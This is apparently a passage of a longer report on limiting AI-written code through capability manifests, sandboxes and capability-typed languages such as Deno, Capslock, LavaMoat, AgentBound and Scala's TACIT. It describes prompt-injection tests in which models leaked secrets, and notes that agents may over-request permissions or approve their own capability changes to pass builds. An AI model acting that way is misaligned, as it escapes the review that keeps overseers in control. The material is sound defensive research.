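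A developer can separate the package by running it in a *Web Worker*, a thread that exchanges messages with the main program. Deno lets a worker inherit the main program's permissions, have none, or receive its own set. The parser could have none, and the main program could send it the text of each invoice. The code that starts the worker sets these permissions. A program can also read a settings file when it starts and then give up its permission to read. Both steps reduce what a malicious package could do, but a reviewer who reads only `deno.json` won't see them because they are in the code.

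Packages also tend to request access they don't need. Deno describes dependencies that try to read 20 environment variables or look for settings in the user's home folder. They still work if a variable is missing but crash if Deno refuses access. Deno now has an "ignore" setting that makes the variables and files appear not to exist, so a developer can keep the manifest's permissions narrow without rewriting the package.

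With WASI, the parser could be a separate component. Its world would import nothing and export one function, which takes the text of an invoice and returns the amounts. The host would connect the two components, and a reviewer could see from the parser's world that it can't open files or contact the accounting system. The parser could still return wrong amounts. Because a component keeps its memory between calls, it could also retain data from one invoice while parsing the next, which Joe-E's picture-decoding plug-ins could not do.

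Splitting a program this way doesn't have to make it slow. The Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* estimates that connecting web services as components inside one process, instead of over a network, cuts the time for a call from milliseconds to nanoseconds. The larger obstacle is that somebody has to decide where to split the program. If the developer compiles the parser into the exporter's component, the parser shares all the exporter's imports, just as a package in Deno shares the program's permissions. An AI agent asked for a working exporter has little reason to separate the two unless its instructions require it. A company could set the component boundaries in advance, as Joe-E's designers suggested for modules.

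### Tools for agents and code that nobody reviews

Wassette applies WASI's model to AI agents. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) presents it as a way for agents to find and install tools they lack. The tools are WebAssembly components, which Wassette connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI models access to tools. Each component has its own policy and starts with no access to files, the network or environment variables.

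In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asks GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to load a component that fetches web pages, and Copilot asks for confirmation before installing it. The user then asks for a summary of a post on a Microsoft blog. The component has no permission to contact the blog's host, so the user gets a request to allow that one host. After the user agrees, the component fetches the post and Copilot summarizes it.

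In this arrangement, the user approves the manifest one line at a time while waiting for a task to finish. That makes each request easier to understand, because the user knows what the agent is trying to do. It also means the user may never look at the whole list. Microsoft advises people to review components' permissions periodically, but nothing in the demonstration prompts them to.

The agent also helps write the manifest. Microsoft recommends that users grant permissions by asking the agent in ordinary language, and the agent then calls the Wassette tool that changes the policy. Microsoft warns in the announcement that agents sometimes need prompting, and suggests "please fix the permission errors", which leaves the agent to work out which permissions to add. The sandbox still blocks anything outside the policy, so the manifest remains sound, but how tight it stays depends on the agent's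 choices and on whether the user reads the confirmation requests.

Microsoft's documentation tells users to avoid wildcards where possible, but its list of commonly used domains includes `*.amazonaws.com`. Anyone can rent storage from Amazon under that domain, so a reviewer who saw it in a policy would learn almost nothing about who might receive the data.

In February 2026, the company behind Deno went further towards running code that nobody reads by launching a hosted service called Deno Sandbox. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Deno Sandbox* that the service is separate from the Deno runtime and can also run other languages. Deno says its customers were increasingly building platforms where users generate code with AI that runs immediately, without review. Such code often needs network access and real passwords or keys.

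Deno Sandbox runs each program in its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer that starts in under a second. The developer can list the hosts the program may contact, and the service blocks all other requests at the machine's boundary. This is close to the strong form of the proposal, except that a developer may use the same list for all the programs that a platform's users generate. That list has to cover everything any of them needs, so it will be too broad for most of them.

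Deno Sandbox also protects secrets better than an ordinary permission does. Suppose the accounting system did require a key. With `--allow-env=ACCOUNTING_KEY`, the exporter could read the key and copy it into the summary file. In Deno Sandbox, the developer ties the key to the accounting host, and the exporter gets only a placeholder. The service substitutes the real key when the exporter sends a request to that host. Copying the placeholder into the summary file would not expose the key, but the exporter could still use the key to make any request the accounting system accepts.

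In their documentation, Deno's developers recommend containing untrusted programs with a combination of limited permissions, a restricted worker, the operating system's own sandboxing and a virtual machine, rather than with permissions alone.

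## Inferring a manifest from existing code

Somebody has to write Deno's permission set or WASI's grants. If an AI agent writes the exporter, the same agent will probably write its manifest, and it may request more than the exporter needs because broad permissions rarely cause errors. The libraries that the exporter uses usually have no manifest. A tool can address both problems by analyzing the code to infer which capabilities it uses.

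A manifest inferred from code describes what the code does, which may differ from what the task needs. If the exporter secretly sent invoices to a stranger's server, an accurate tool would list network access, just as it would for an exporter that used the network legitimately. A reviewer therefore still has to compare the list with the task. A tool can also compare the inferred list with the author's to find declared permissions that the code never uses, as Stowaway did for Android apps.

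### How Capslock traces capabilities

Capslock, Google's tool for Go, starts from the standard library, the code through which most Go programs reach files, the network and other programs. According to Google's documentation, each library package has a default label, and labels on individual functions can override it. For example, the default for the `os` package is the catch-all label OPERATING_SYSTEM, but `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, has the label FILES. Some functions have the label SAFE, so Capslock doesn't analyze them further. A wrong SAFE label would therefore hide any capabilities reached through that function, much like a mistake in taming Joe-E's library.

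Capslock then builds a *call graph*, a map of which functions may call which others. It follows the calls from the program's own functions to the labeled ones, however many steps away they are. For each capability it finds, it can print an example *call path*, the chain of functions that leads to the privileged operation.

Suppose the agent wrote the exporter in Go and used an outside package called `parser` to read the invoices. A simplified call graph would be:

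```text
main
├── readInvoices
│   ├── os.ReadFile              FILES
│   └── parser.Parse
│       └── parser.scan
│           └── exec.Cmd.Run     EXEC
├── writeSummary
│   └── os.WriteFile             FILES
└── postTotals
    └── http.Post                NETWORK
```

A function has the capabilities on its own label plus those of every function it calls. If L(f) is the set of labels on function f, and f calls the functions g₁ to gₙ, then its full set of capabilities is:

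C(f) = L(f) ∪ C(g₁) ∪ … ∪ C(gₙ)

Working up from the bottom, `parser.scan` has EXEC because it starts another program. `parser.Parse` calls it, so `parser.Parse` has EXEC too. `readInvoices` has FILES from reading the invoices and EXEC from the parser. `writeSummary` has FILES, `postTotals` has NETWORK, and `main` has all three. (If functions call one another in a circle, repeating the calculation until no set grows gives the answer.)

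EXEC isn't in the exporter's plain-language manifest, so it should surprise a reviewer. The call path runs from `main` through `readInvoices`, `parser.Parse` and `parser.scan` to `exec.Cmd.Run`, which shows the reviewer where to look. Capslock would also mark the capability as transitive, meaning the exporter reaches it through a dependency.

The other two labels are much less informative to a reviewer, because FILES covers reading, changing and deleting any file, and NETWORK covers every host. Capslock's list is much less specific than the Deno permission set, so it is more useful as a guide to where to look than as a manifest to enforce.

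Google's *Examples* applies Capslock to code from an August 2022 attack, in which someone copied thousands of GitHub projects and added a malicious function. The function sent the machine's environment variables to a server and ran whatever commands came back. Capslock lists eight capabilities, including NETWORK and EXEC, for about 25 lines of code. A reviewer would spot the problem immediately on reading those lines, but might never reach them among thousands of others.

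### Calls that never happen and calls the graph misses

The exporter may never start another program, despite the EXEC label. Suppose `parser.Parse` calls `parser.scan` only when its setting for scanned invoices is on, and the exporter always leaves that setting off. The analysis still reports EXEC because, according to Google's *Caveats*, it assumes that any block of code in a function might run.

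Go's interfaces cause similar false alarms. An interface lets code work with any object that has certain methods, such as any object the code can read from. Capslock works out which types the object might have, and these can include types that never occur on that path. This is probably why its list for the 2022 attack includes FILES, although the malicious function doesn't open a file itself.

False alarms waste a reviewer's time, but they don't let code exceed its manifest. Missing calls are more dangerous. Several features of Go can hide calls from the analysis, and Capslock usually reports the feature itself as a capability:

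| Feature | Why it can hide calls | What Capslock reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Code can create objects and types that the analysis can't follow | REFLECT, unless it can rule out extra capabilities |
| Starting other programs | Their code is outside the graph | EXEC |
| Unsafe pointers | Code can overwrite other code in memory | UNSAFE_POINTER |
| C code | Capslock can't analyze it | CGO |
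| Assembly code | Capslock can't analyze it | ARBITRARY_EXECUTION |
| Data races | Uncoordinated use of the same variable can produce any behavior | Nothing |

These labels mean that the rest of the list may be incomplete. They are also common in harmless code. Capslock reports REFLECT, UNSAFE_POINTER and EXEC when it analyzes itself, so a reviewer can't treat each one as a sign of an attack. A data race produces no warning. A program is unlikely to gain network access through a data race by accident, but a hostile author could write one for that purpose.

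Other tools can miss calls without warning. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) describes a Java program that uses reflection to load a class whose name isn't fixed in the source code. OPAL, an analysis tool for Java, leaves the resulting call out of its graph and doesn't alert the user. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found that static call graphs of real Android apps lacked many methods that the apps called when they ran, partly because of implicit calls, which don't appear as ordinary calls in the code.

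In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) measured how much Capslock misses. They ran five large Go projects and recorded each package's requests to the operating system. Then they planted malicious code in each package that had run, one package at a time. They counted an attack as detected if the malicious code needed a capability that the tool had not already attributed to the package. This roughly tests whether a capability diff would have revealed the attack.

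The largest project was Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. It ran code from 441 packages, but only 159 of them appeared in Capslock's call graph. In one test, the malicious code sent system information to a remote server. Capslock would have revealed this code in 102 of those 159 packages, and GoLeash, the run-time tool that Cesarano and colleagues built, would have revealed it in all 159. Across the five projects, Capslock detected this attack in 176 of the 288 packages that both tools could analyze, and GoLeash detected it in 284.

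Cesarano and colleagues attribute most of this gap to Capslock's broad labels. A package that can already read files gains no new label when malicious code makes it write them too. In a sample of cases, they also found that Capslock sometimes missed capabilities that the code clearly used. So an empty diff from Capslock is weak evidence that a change is harmless, at least when someone is trying to hide an attack.

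Recording a program while it runs also leaves gaps, because it captures only the code that runs. Capslock's graph for Kubernetes included 721 packages that the test workload never used. Capslock detected the attack in 469 of them, while GoLeash could detect it in none. If the exporter does something different on December 31, a manifest recorded in June may block it. If malicious code acts during the recording, the manifest will list its capabilities as normal behavior.

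Someone also has to run the code before knowing what it can do. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* describes an experimental Rust tool, cargo-capslock, that offers both methods. The run-time version does not yet confine the program it records, so the user has to trust the code enough to run it. For AI-written code, it would be safer to record inside a sandbox and have a person compare the result with a static analysis before enforcing it.

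### Failing a build when capabilities grow

The weak form of the proposal depends on capability diffs. Google's *capslock* (2025) has a command that lists the capabilities added between two versions of a project. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) automates this comparison by storing the current capabilities in a file and failing the build if the code later gains another one. The error message gives the call path, so a developer can see, for example, that an image-processing library now starts another program.

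If the developer expected the change, they can accept the new list with one command. An AI agent told to make the build pass could run that command too, so a person has to approve changes to the stored file, as with `deno.json`.

The check can also be very loose. The documentation advises most projects to ignore "noisy" capabilities, and its sample configuration ignores FILES and NETWORK. With those settings, the exporter could begin contacting outside hosts without failing the build. Even if the check included NETWORK, contacting a second host would not count as a new capability.

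A capability check would probably not fail builds often if AI agents maintain established packages much as people do. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of version updates to Go packages add a capability. They explain that a package's initial behavior usually establishes the capabilities it needs.

The figure is of little use for judging new AI-written programs. The first version of the exporter has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone has to judge all its capabilities. A young application that gains features every week may also add capabilities more often than a mature library does. But one release of a package can combine dozens of changes, so the share of individual changes that add a capability could be well below 2%. Broad labels lower the figure. It also doesn't show that the other 98% of updates are safe.

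McClintock and Dethridge also found that 9% of Go packages have a dependency that uses `os/exec`, the package for starting other programs. An agent that adds a library for a small job may therefore give its program this ability even if the program's own code never uses `os/exec`. As in Deno, this ability can amount to full access, so it is worth watching.

Choosing a different library can sometimes avoid the problem. *What's in a Package?* (Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues, 2024) compared Java libraries for dependency injection, a technique for connecting the parts of a program, by checking for calls to 227 sensitive functions. The library dagger called none, while spring-context called 53 and reached 10 of the 15 kinds of capability counted. Rahman and colleagues caution that a sensitive call may be needed and may not be risky. Still, a company could require an agent to explain why it chose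 the library with more capabilities.

### Separate policies for JavaScript packages

Unlike Deno, LavaMoat, a tool for JavaScript programs, gives each package its own policy. It scans the dependencies, works out what each one uses and writes the result to a file called `policy.json`. In a JavaScript version of the exporter, part of that file might be:

```json
{
  "resources": {
    "invoice-parser": {
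      "builtin": { "fs.readFile": true },
      "packages": { "invoice-parser>text-scanner": true }
    },
    "invoice-parser>text-scanner": {
      "builtin": { "child_process.spawn": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The parser may read files and use the text scanner, and only the text scanner may start other programs. LavaMoat can often identify the individual functions a package uses, so its policy can distinguish reading a file from writing one, which Capslock's labels can't do. The policy doesn't restrict which files the parser may read. The longer name `invoice-parser>text-scanner` records how the program reaches the package, so a malicious package with the same published name can't simply take over the text scanner's permissions.

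According to LavaMoat's *Using Policies*, developers put their corrections in a second file, which takes priority over the generated one. The scan may miss a permission because JavaScript code can choose what to use while it runs. It may also grant too much. For example, a package that needs only environment variables may get the whole `process` object, which can also be used to start other programs.

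LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* warns that the first generated policy provides no security by itself. If a dependency is already malicious, the scan grants it whatever access its code uses. The protection comes from a person who notices, for example, that a package for formatting text has been given network access. A policy that an agent regenerates after updating a dependency needs the same review.

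LavaMoat's policy also doesn't restrict the application's own code, so the exporter that the AI agent wrote could still read the payroll folder, even though LavaMoat confined its libraries. A company would also need to run the whole program inside Deno, a container or something similar.

*Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler system with four permissions: network, filesystem, process and all. A package needs "all" if it uses language features that could bypass the other limits, such as running text as code. A package also needs every permission its dependencies need, so a reviewer doesn't have to inspect those dependencies separately. Package authors would declare the permissions, and a modified version of Node.js would enforce them.

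To estimate how well this would work, Ferreira and colleagues inferred permissions for 604,159 packages. Of these, 31.9% needed none, 9.4% needed some but not "all", and 58.7% needed "all". Most of the packages in the last group needed "all" only because of a dependency. The researchers also checked 30 random packages by hand and found that the inferred permissions were right for 23. For the other seven, the tool had assigned "all" unnecessarily.

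They then replayed three real attacks that had used malicious updates to trusted packages. The earlier versions had needed no permissions, so the system blocked all three attacks. The malicious eslint-scope update, for instance, tried to read the user's npm credentials and send them over the network. To succeed, the attacker would have had to request permissions the package had never needed. The system slowed programs by an average of 0.2%.

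Ferreira and colleagues also tracked a year of updates to the dependencies of 100 widely used packages. Of 5,042 updates, 52% were to packages that needed no permissions before or after, and only 27, or 0.5%, needed more than before. For 20 complete applications, however, only 6% of updates were to packages without permissions, while 86% were to packages with "all". A package with "all" can't request more, so its updates never show a permission change. AI agents often write applications, so the less encouraging application figures are more relevant to them.

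More detailed labels reduce this problem. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025), a tool for Node.js, divides privileged operations into seven capabilities, infers a list of them for each package and enforces that list as the program runs. It blocked 66 of 67 known attacks. It has a separate capability for running text as code, so a package that does this doesn't automatically get file and network access as well.

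### Manifests written by a language model

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) used language models to write manifests for MCP servers, the programs that give AI agents tools through the Model Context Protocol. These servers often run with all the access their user has. The manifests use a fixed vocabulary of permissions, based partly on Android's, that includes reading files, deleting files, contacting the network and recording sound.

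A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, examined each server's code and documentation five times and wrote a draft manifest each time, with a reason for every capability. A larger model, GPT-5, then compared the drafts with the code and wrote the final version. Repeating the first step seems to have mainly helped remove unnecessary capabilities. The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular servers, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, for a total of $99.25. Most servers needed to contact the network (83.1%), and most needed to read files (74.1%).

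To check the results, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifest was identical for 28 of them. Another 14 differed by one capability, and the worst differed by four. Bühler and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.5%, because only 29 of 816 entries were wrong. That figure overstates the result, since many entries record that a server doesn't need something unusual, such as Bluetooth. For a reviewer, it matters more that 20 of the 48 manifests contained at least one error.

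Of AgentBound's 29 errors, 23 were missing capabilities and 6 were unnecessary ones. Missing capabilities are less dangerous because, when the system enforces a manifest, they usually make the server fail, and somebody will probably notice. An unnecessary capability causes no failure, so it can stay in the manifest for years.

The researchers also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't reply. Those who gave a verdict accepted 17 manifests and rejected 4. One developer pointed out that a server used only web services and didn't need to read files. None reported a missing capability, although omissions were the most common error in the hand-checked sample. The manifests that got replies may have had no omissions, or missing capabilities may be harder to notice than wrong ones.

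AgentBound enforces the manifest by running each server in a container, isolated from the rest of the machine. For a general entry such as "read files", the user must also approve a particular folder before the server can start, and the container exposes only that folder. For network access, AgentBound looks up the addresses of the approved hosts and blocks all others. In one test, a malicious map server tried to switch from Google's address to an attacker's, and the container blocked the connection. AgentBound could not stop attacks that stayed within the approved permissions.

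Enforcement works the same way whoever wrote the manifest, but the generation step depends on a model's judgment. Fixed rules are one alternative, and *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a tool that applies them to Python code and tool descriptions. Capslock also follows fixed rules and ignores comments and documentation. A language model reads both, so a hostile author could write a comment claiming that a harmless feature needs access to every file. Bühler and colleagues tested enforcement against malicious servers, but they generated the manifests from benign versions or wrote them by hand. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how well the generator would handle code written to deceive it.

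## Languages that put capabilities in the types of AI-written code

A manifest in a separate file can be wrong about the code, whoever wrote it. Some programming languages avoid this by having each function's type declare which capabilities the function may use. The compiler checks these declarations before the program runs. If an AI agent adds a network call to the exporter without also changing a declaration, the program won't compile. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Scala 3 is so far the only production-ready language whose types track capabilities.

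### Reading a capture set

A type normally describes what kind of value something is, such as a number, a text or a function. Scala 3's *capture checking* adds a *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that the value may use. Suppose the exporter holds a capability called `accounting`, the object that posts daily totals, and defines this function:

```scala
val post: Int ->{accounting} Unit =
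  total => accounting.send(total)
```

A reviewer can read the first line from left to right:

- `val post` names the function.
- `Int` means that it takes a whole number.
- `->` marks it as a function.
- `{accounting}` is the capture set. The function may use this capability and no others.
- `Unit` means that it returns nothing useful, so people call it only for its effect.

An arrow with no set after it, as in `Int -> Int`, marks a *pure function*, which can't use any capability. The double arrow `=>` marks a function that may use any capability. The types of other values list their capabilities after a caret. In Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, `Logger^{out}` is the type of a logger that can write to the file `out`. A plain `Logger` holds no capabilities, and a `Logger^` may hold any. Because double arrows and bare carets allow any capability, they deserve a second look in AI-written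 code.

The capture set is an upper bound on the capabilities the code can use. Like Capslock's lists, it can include a capability that the code uses only in a branch that never runs. The compiler also accepts a set that is larger than necessary, because code may use fewer capabilities than its type allows. Unlike Capslock's labels, the entries in a capture set name particular objects instead of categories such as NETWORK.

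Capture sets also cover what an object stores. In Joe-E, a reviewer must read a class to learn which references its objects store, but in Scala the object's type lists them. During tests of TACIT, an agent system described below, a model wrote a function that accepted a plain `FileEntry` and then passed it a file handle connected to the file system. The compiler rejected the program because the types would no longer have shown the file-system capability.

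Scala reduces the bookkeeping that led Midori's programmers to pass around large bundles of capabilities. A function can declare a capability after the word `using`, and the compiler then supplies it at each call. Scala also permits global capabilities such as the console, which Joe-E forbids. It can do this because a function's capture set includes any global capability the function uses. Both features keep code short, but a reviewer has to read a function's signature, not just the line that calls it, to see what the call can do.

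Capture checking is still experimental, although Scala's developers expect to stabilize it soon. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a tree of categories, which lets types refer to capabilities by kind as well as by name. A function could then accept any callback except one that uses the network, without listing every network object. The paper includes a machine-checked proof of safety for a simplified model of the language, but the proof doesn't cover the compiler, which could still contain mistakes.

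### Access that ends with the task

Capture sets can also limit how long code keeps a capability. TACIT's library has a function that grants access to one folder for the duration of one block of code. In simplified form, its signature is:

```scala
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)
  (block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The caller supplies a folder and a block. The function creates a file-system capability for that folder, passes it to the block, and cancels it when the block finishes. It returns whatever the block returned, which can be of any type `T`. A program might try to keep the access for later:

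```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("invoices"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("march.csv").read()

later()
```

This block returns a function that would read the file only when called, by which time the access should have ended. The function has type `() ->{fs} String` because it uses `fs`, but `T` must be a type that makes sense outside the block, where `fs` doesn't exist. No type fits, so the compiler rejects the program. A model made a similar mistake in the TACIT experiments when it tried to return a list of file handles from such a block.

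### Secrets that code can process but not reveal

The exporter's manifest can't show whether the program copies suppliers' bank details into the summary file, and a sandbox such as Deno's would not stop it. Pure functions can block this particular leak. TACIT puts sensitive data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code can't take the data out, but it can pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result. The method accepts only pure functions. If the library returned each invoice in such a wrapper, the leak would look like this:

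```scala
invoice.map { text =>
  summary.write(text)
}
```

The function inside the braces uses the summary file, so its type is `String ->{summary} Unit`. The `map` method requires a function with an empty capture set, so the compiler reports that `summary` "cannot flow into capture set {}" and the program never runs. Models in the experiments wrote code like this, including one program that tried to print a GitHub key.

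The exporter still has to post its totals, and a total calculated from wrapped invoices is wrapped too. The company would need to supply a function that accepts a wrapped total and sends it to the accounting system. Somebody has to decide which wrapped values may go where. Even a function limited to totals could be abused, because a malicious exporter could encode part of a bank account number in the digits of a total.

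### How TACIT runs an agent's code

Researchers at EPFL in Lausanne built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a server that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. Instead of calling tools one by one, the agent sends the server short Scala programs. The server runs a program only if the compiler accepts it, and the program can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library. The agent receives the result or the compiler's error message and continues from there.

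In one example from the paper, a company wants an agent to compare confidential contracts and summarize the changes. A person first prepares an environment with a document database, one output file, a tool for comparing texts, and a language model that has no tools and keeps no history. People review this environment before the agent starts. The agent can then write any code using those items, and nobody has to read the code to know that it can't send a contract over the internet.

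This reverses the usual order of the proposal, because the person approves the list of capabilities before any code exists, and the AI can't add to it. The benefit is smaller in TACIT's general library, where the agent's own program specifies the folder, hosts or commands it requests when it calls functions such as `requestFileSystem`. The library then enforces that choice, for example by refusing any path outside the folder, but the AI has in effect written its own manifest. A company that wanted to set the limits itself would have to fix them in the library or in a prepared environment, as in the contracts example.

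The agent's main model usually runs in the cloud, and TACIT treats it as untrusted. When a program prints wrapped data, the user sees the contents in the terminal, but the agent receives only asterisks. If the task requires understanding the data, the program can send it to a second, trusted model that runs locally and returns a wrapped answer. Hostile instructions in a document might cause the local model to write a bad summary, but that model has no tools to misuse.

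The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala. The typed descriptions of the tools for each test domain took a few hundred more. That is about as long as the exporter, so preparing an environment for a single small program would save little reading. The effort makes more sense if many programs share the environment or agents write new programs every day.

*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same type system to programs with holes that an agent fills in. The agent's code can use only the capabilities in scope at the hole. A person could write the few lines that open the invoices folder and leave the arithmetic to the agent.

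### What people still have to trust

The trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes the programs, and the local model if there is one. It excludes everything the agent writes and the files and web pages the agent reads.

Ordinary Scala has features that can make the compiler lose track of a capability. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language for AI-generated and other unreviewed code, with six rules:

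- Programs can't convert a value to another type without a check.
- They can't use the module of explicitly unsafe capture-checking features.
- They can't use annotations that turn checks off.
- They can't use reflection to inspect or call code at run time.
- They must compile with capture checking on, including the tracking of changes to data.
- They can use global objects only if those objects are themselves safe.

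The last rule raises the same problem that Joe-E's designers had with Java's library. Scala's developers assume that a chosen part of the standard library is safe. A programmer can add other modules by marking them `@assumeSafe`, but the compiler doesn't check that claim, so the programmer is responsible for verifying it. A person therefore needs to review each marked module, and an agent must not be able to mark its own code.

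Programmers can also use the annotation to require a person's approval before a dangerous action. In one of Scala's examples, an annotated module shows the user each email and sends it only if the user agrees. An agent's program can call this module but not the ordinary mailer that the module uses.

Safe mode allows exceptions, even though they can carry information out of a function, because almost any operation can cause one. TACIT contains them at run time instead. If a function working on wrapped data fails, TACIT hides the error message, which might include the secret. The agent then sees what looks like a success while the user gets an empty answer, which must make some bugs hard to find.

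A program could still leak one bit of a secret by running for a longer or shorter time depending on the bit's value. Scala's checks don't apply inside other programs that an agent starts, so the researchers recommend adding a sandbox if the agent is allowed to start them. They also acknowledge that safe mode still needs a formal argument that it provides the intended guarantees, since the existing machine-checked proofs cover only the underlying type system.

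### How well it worked in tests

The main safety test used a software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. The researchers paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 *prompt injections*, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads. Some were disguised as system messages, and others included ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. In 11 further tasks, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. Each model therefore had 131 trials, run with and without the typed wrapper.

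With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output in any trial. Without it, 98.5% of trials were secure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% for MiniMax M2.5. Most of the failures were on malicious tasks. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections but leaked secrets in 2 of the 11 malicious tasks, while MiniMax failed on 3 injections and 8 malicious tasks.

The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. The researchers think Sonnet's gap may come from their setup, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

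A perfect score here is good evidence that the wrapper works as designed when a model has been tricked into leaking secrets, but weaker evidence that it would stop an expert attacker. The published attacks are designed to fool the model, and none of those described targets a bug in the compiler or a badly marked library module. The test also counted only secrets that appeared in the agent's output.

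The researchers then adapted AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection benchmark covering banking, office work, Slack and travel. Across two models and 1,926 attack trials, one attack succeeded. The user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews. Hardly anyone would call that a security failure, but the benchmark counted the attack as successful because the quote included the other hotel's name.

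CaMeL, an earlier defense that tracks sensitive data while a program runs, also let through just one attack on the same models. The share of ordinary tasks completed differed more:

| AgentDojo domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
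| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The paper calls these scores comparable, but o4-mini-high did worse with TACIT in all four domains and scored more than 28 percentage points lower on office work.

The AgentDojo version may also have been a weak test of the purity rule. Its instructions to the model include a warning that side effects inside a `map` function happen immediately, and the published signature of the money-sending function lists no capability. Programs could therefore apparently take actions such as sending money while handling wrapped data. The attacks probably failed mostly because the agent never received the hostile text, which went to a separate model without tools.

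Two other benchmarks tested whether writing Scala makes agents perform worse. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 fell from 43.3% to 41.7% with Scala, a difference of five issues.

TACIT depends on people reviewing an environment and noticing when it grants too much. Nobody has tested how well they do this, and the experiments included no reviewers. The programs were mostly short snippets written for one task. A company that keeps the exporter for years would have to review changes to its signatures, and the experiments don't show how well people would do that.

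### Languages for AI authors and human reviewers

Other projects have designed whole languages on the assumption that AI will write the code. Aver is the closest to the proposal. Its documentation describes a workflow in which AI writes the program and people review "contracts and intent". Every function that affects the outside world lists its effects after an exclamation mark. The exporter's posting function might begin like this:

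```text
fn postTotal(total: Int) -> Result<HttpResponse, String>
    ? "Sends one day's total to the accounting system."
    ! [Http.post]
```

The question mark introduces a plain-language description, which the compiler can't verify. The compiler does check the effect list, so the program would not compile if the function also read a file without declaring `Disk.readText`. A function can instead declare `Http`, which covers every kind of web request. Aver's checking tool suggests narrower declarations when it finds one that is too broad.

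An effect in Aver is a kind of operation, whereas a Scala capture set names a particular object. `Http.post` doesn't identify the accounting host. That information goes in a separate policy file:

```toml
[effects.Http]
hosts = ["accounting.internal"]

[effects.Disk]
paths = ["./invoices/**", "./summary.csv"]
```

As with WASI, a reviewer therefore needs both parts. In the documented format, the list of paths doesn't separate reading from writing, so this policy would also allow a function to overwrite invoices. The function's signature would have to declare that it writes files, but the exporter's signature must declare that anyway because it writes a summary.

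Aver can also export a summary of a program's signatures, effects, tests and recorded design decisions. The summary is limited to 10 kilobytes by default, and the tool gives priority to functions with more tests and recorded decisions. Untested functions are therefore among the first it leaves out, which is a reason to raise the limit when reviewing for security.

The documentation's examples show how much such declarations can miss. One function declares that it may read command-line arguments but only prints a word. Another charges an account and declares no effects, and its test accepts a charge of minus 1 as correct.

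Aver's priorities also seem to be shifting. The website for version 0.16 states that "the optimization target is the reviewer, not the generator". The documentation for version 0.27.1 puts readability second, behind certificates that let a separate program verify facts about the compiled code. If those certificates eventually cover most of what matters, people may have less to review, but they will still have to decide whether the certificates verify the right facts.

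Marron (2026), in *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*, proposes a larger system built around a language called Bosque. In the main example, an operation transfers money between accounts. Its declaration has three parts that a reviewer can read:

- the information it receives, which includes a payment token and a spending limit;
- the resource it may touch, written as an address for one bank account;
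- conditions that must hold before it runs.

The conditions require the amount to be positive. It must also be within the limit, unless a tamper-proof log contains the user's approval of this payment. A validation tool called Sundew looks for programs that could break such conditions, and the runtime, Mint, checks the conditions again when the program runs. Mint also confines each task to the addresses it has declared.

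These conditions are much more informative than a line that permits payments, and they could stop some harmful uses of a permission that the program legitimately holds. They are also harder to read than a list of hosts, and a hurried reviewer could misread them, since even the language's designer misdescribes one line in his own example. The code grants access to the payer's account, and one passage explains it that way, but a later passage says that the declaration covers only the payee's account, so the operation can't move money from the payer's.

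AILANG's compiler also checks declared effects, but the language puts less emphasis on human readers. Its designers expect AI to maintain the code as well as write it. A related language, Vera, replaces variable names with numbered references such as `@Int.0`, which may help a model avoid mix-ups but would make the code harder for most people to follow.

So far, these projects have measured AI performance more than human review. AILANG's public benchmark tests eight models on 33 programming tasks. Aver's documentation cites a comparison with versions of Python across 108 code changes, but AI did the reviewing. Marron's paper sets out a vision and doesn't measure review quality. A person would plausibly notice `! [Http.post]` on a function that should only do arithmetic, but it is still an open question whether people do, and how often compared with when they read Python.

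### Whether models can write these languages

AI may struggle with these languages because it learned to program from existing code, and very little of that code uses capture sets or Aver's effect lists. *A Language For Agents* accepts that agents do much better in languages they learned during training. Its author once expected this to lock in today's languages, but now expects more new ones, because other features of a language also affect how well agents work. The programmer jasisz, who designed Aver, mentions benchmarks in which AI did better in Elixir than in far more popular languages. But Elixir has many years of public code, so those results are weak evidence of how AI would do in a language that is a few months old.

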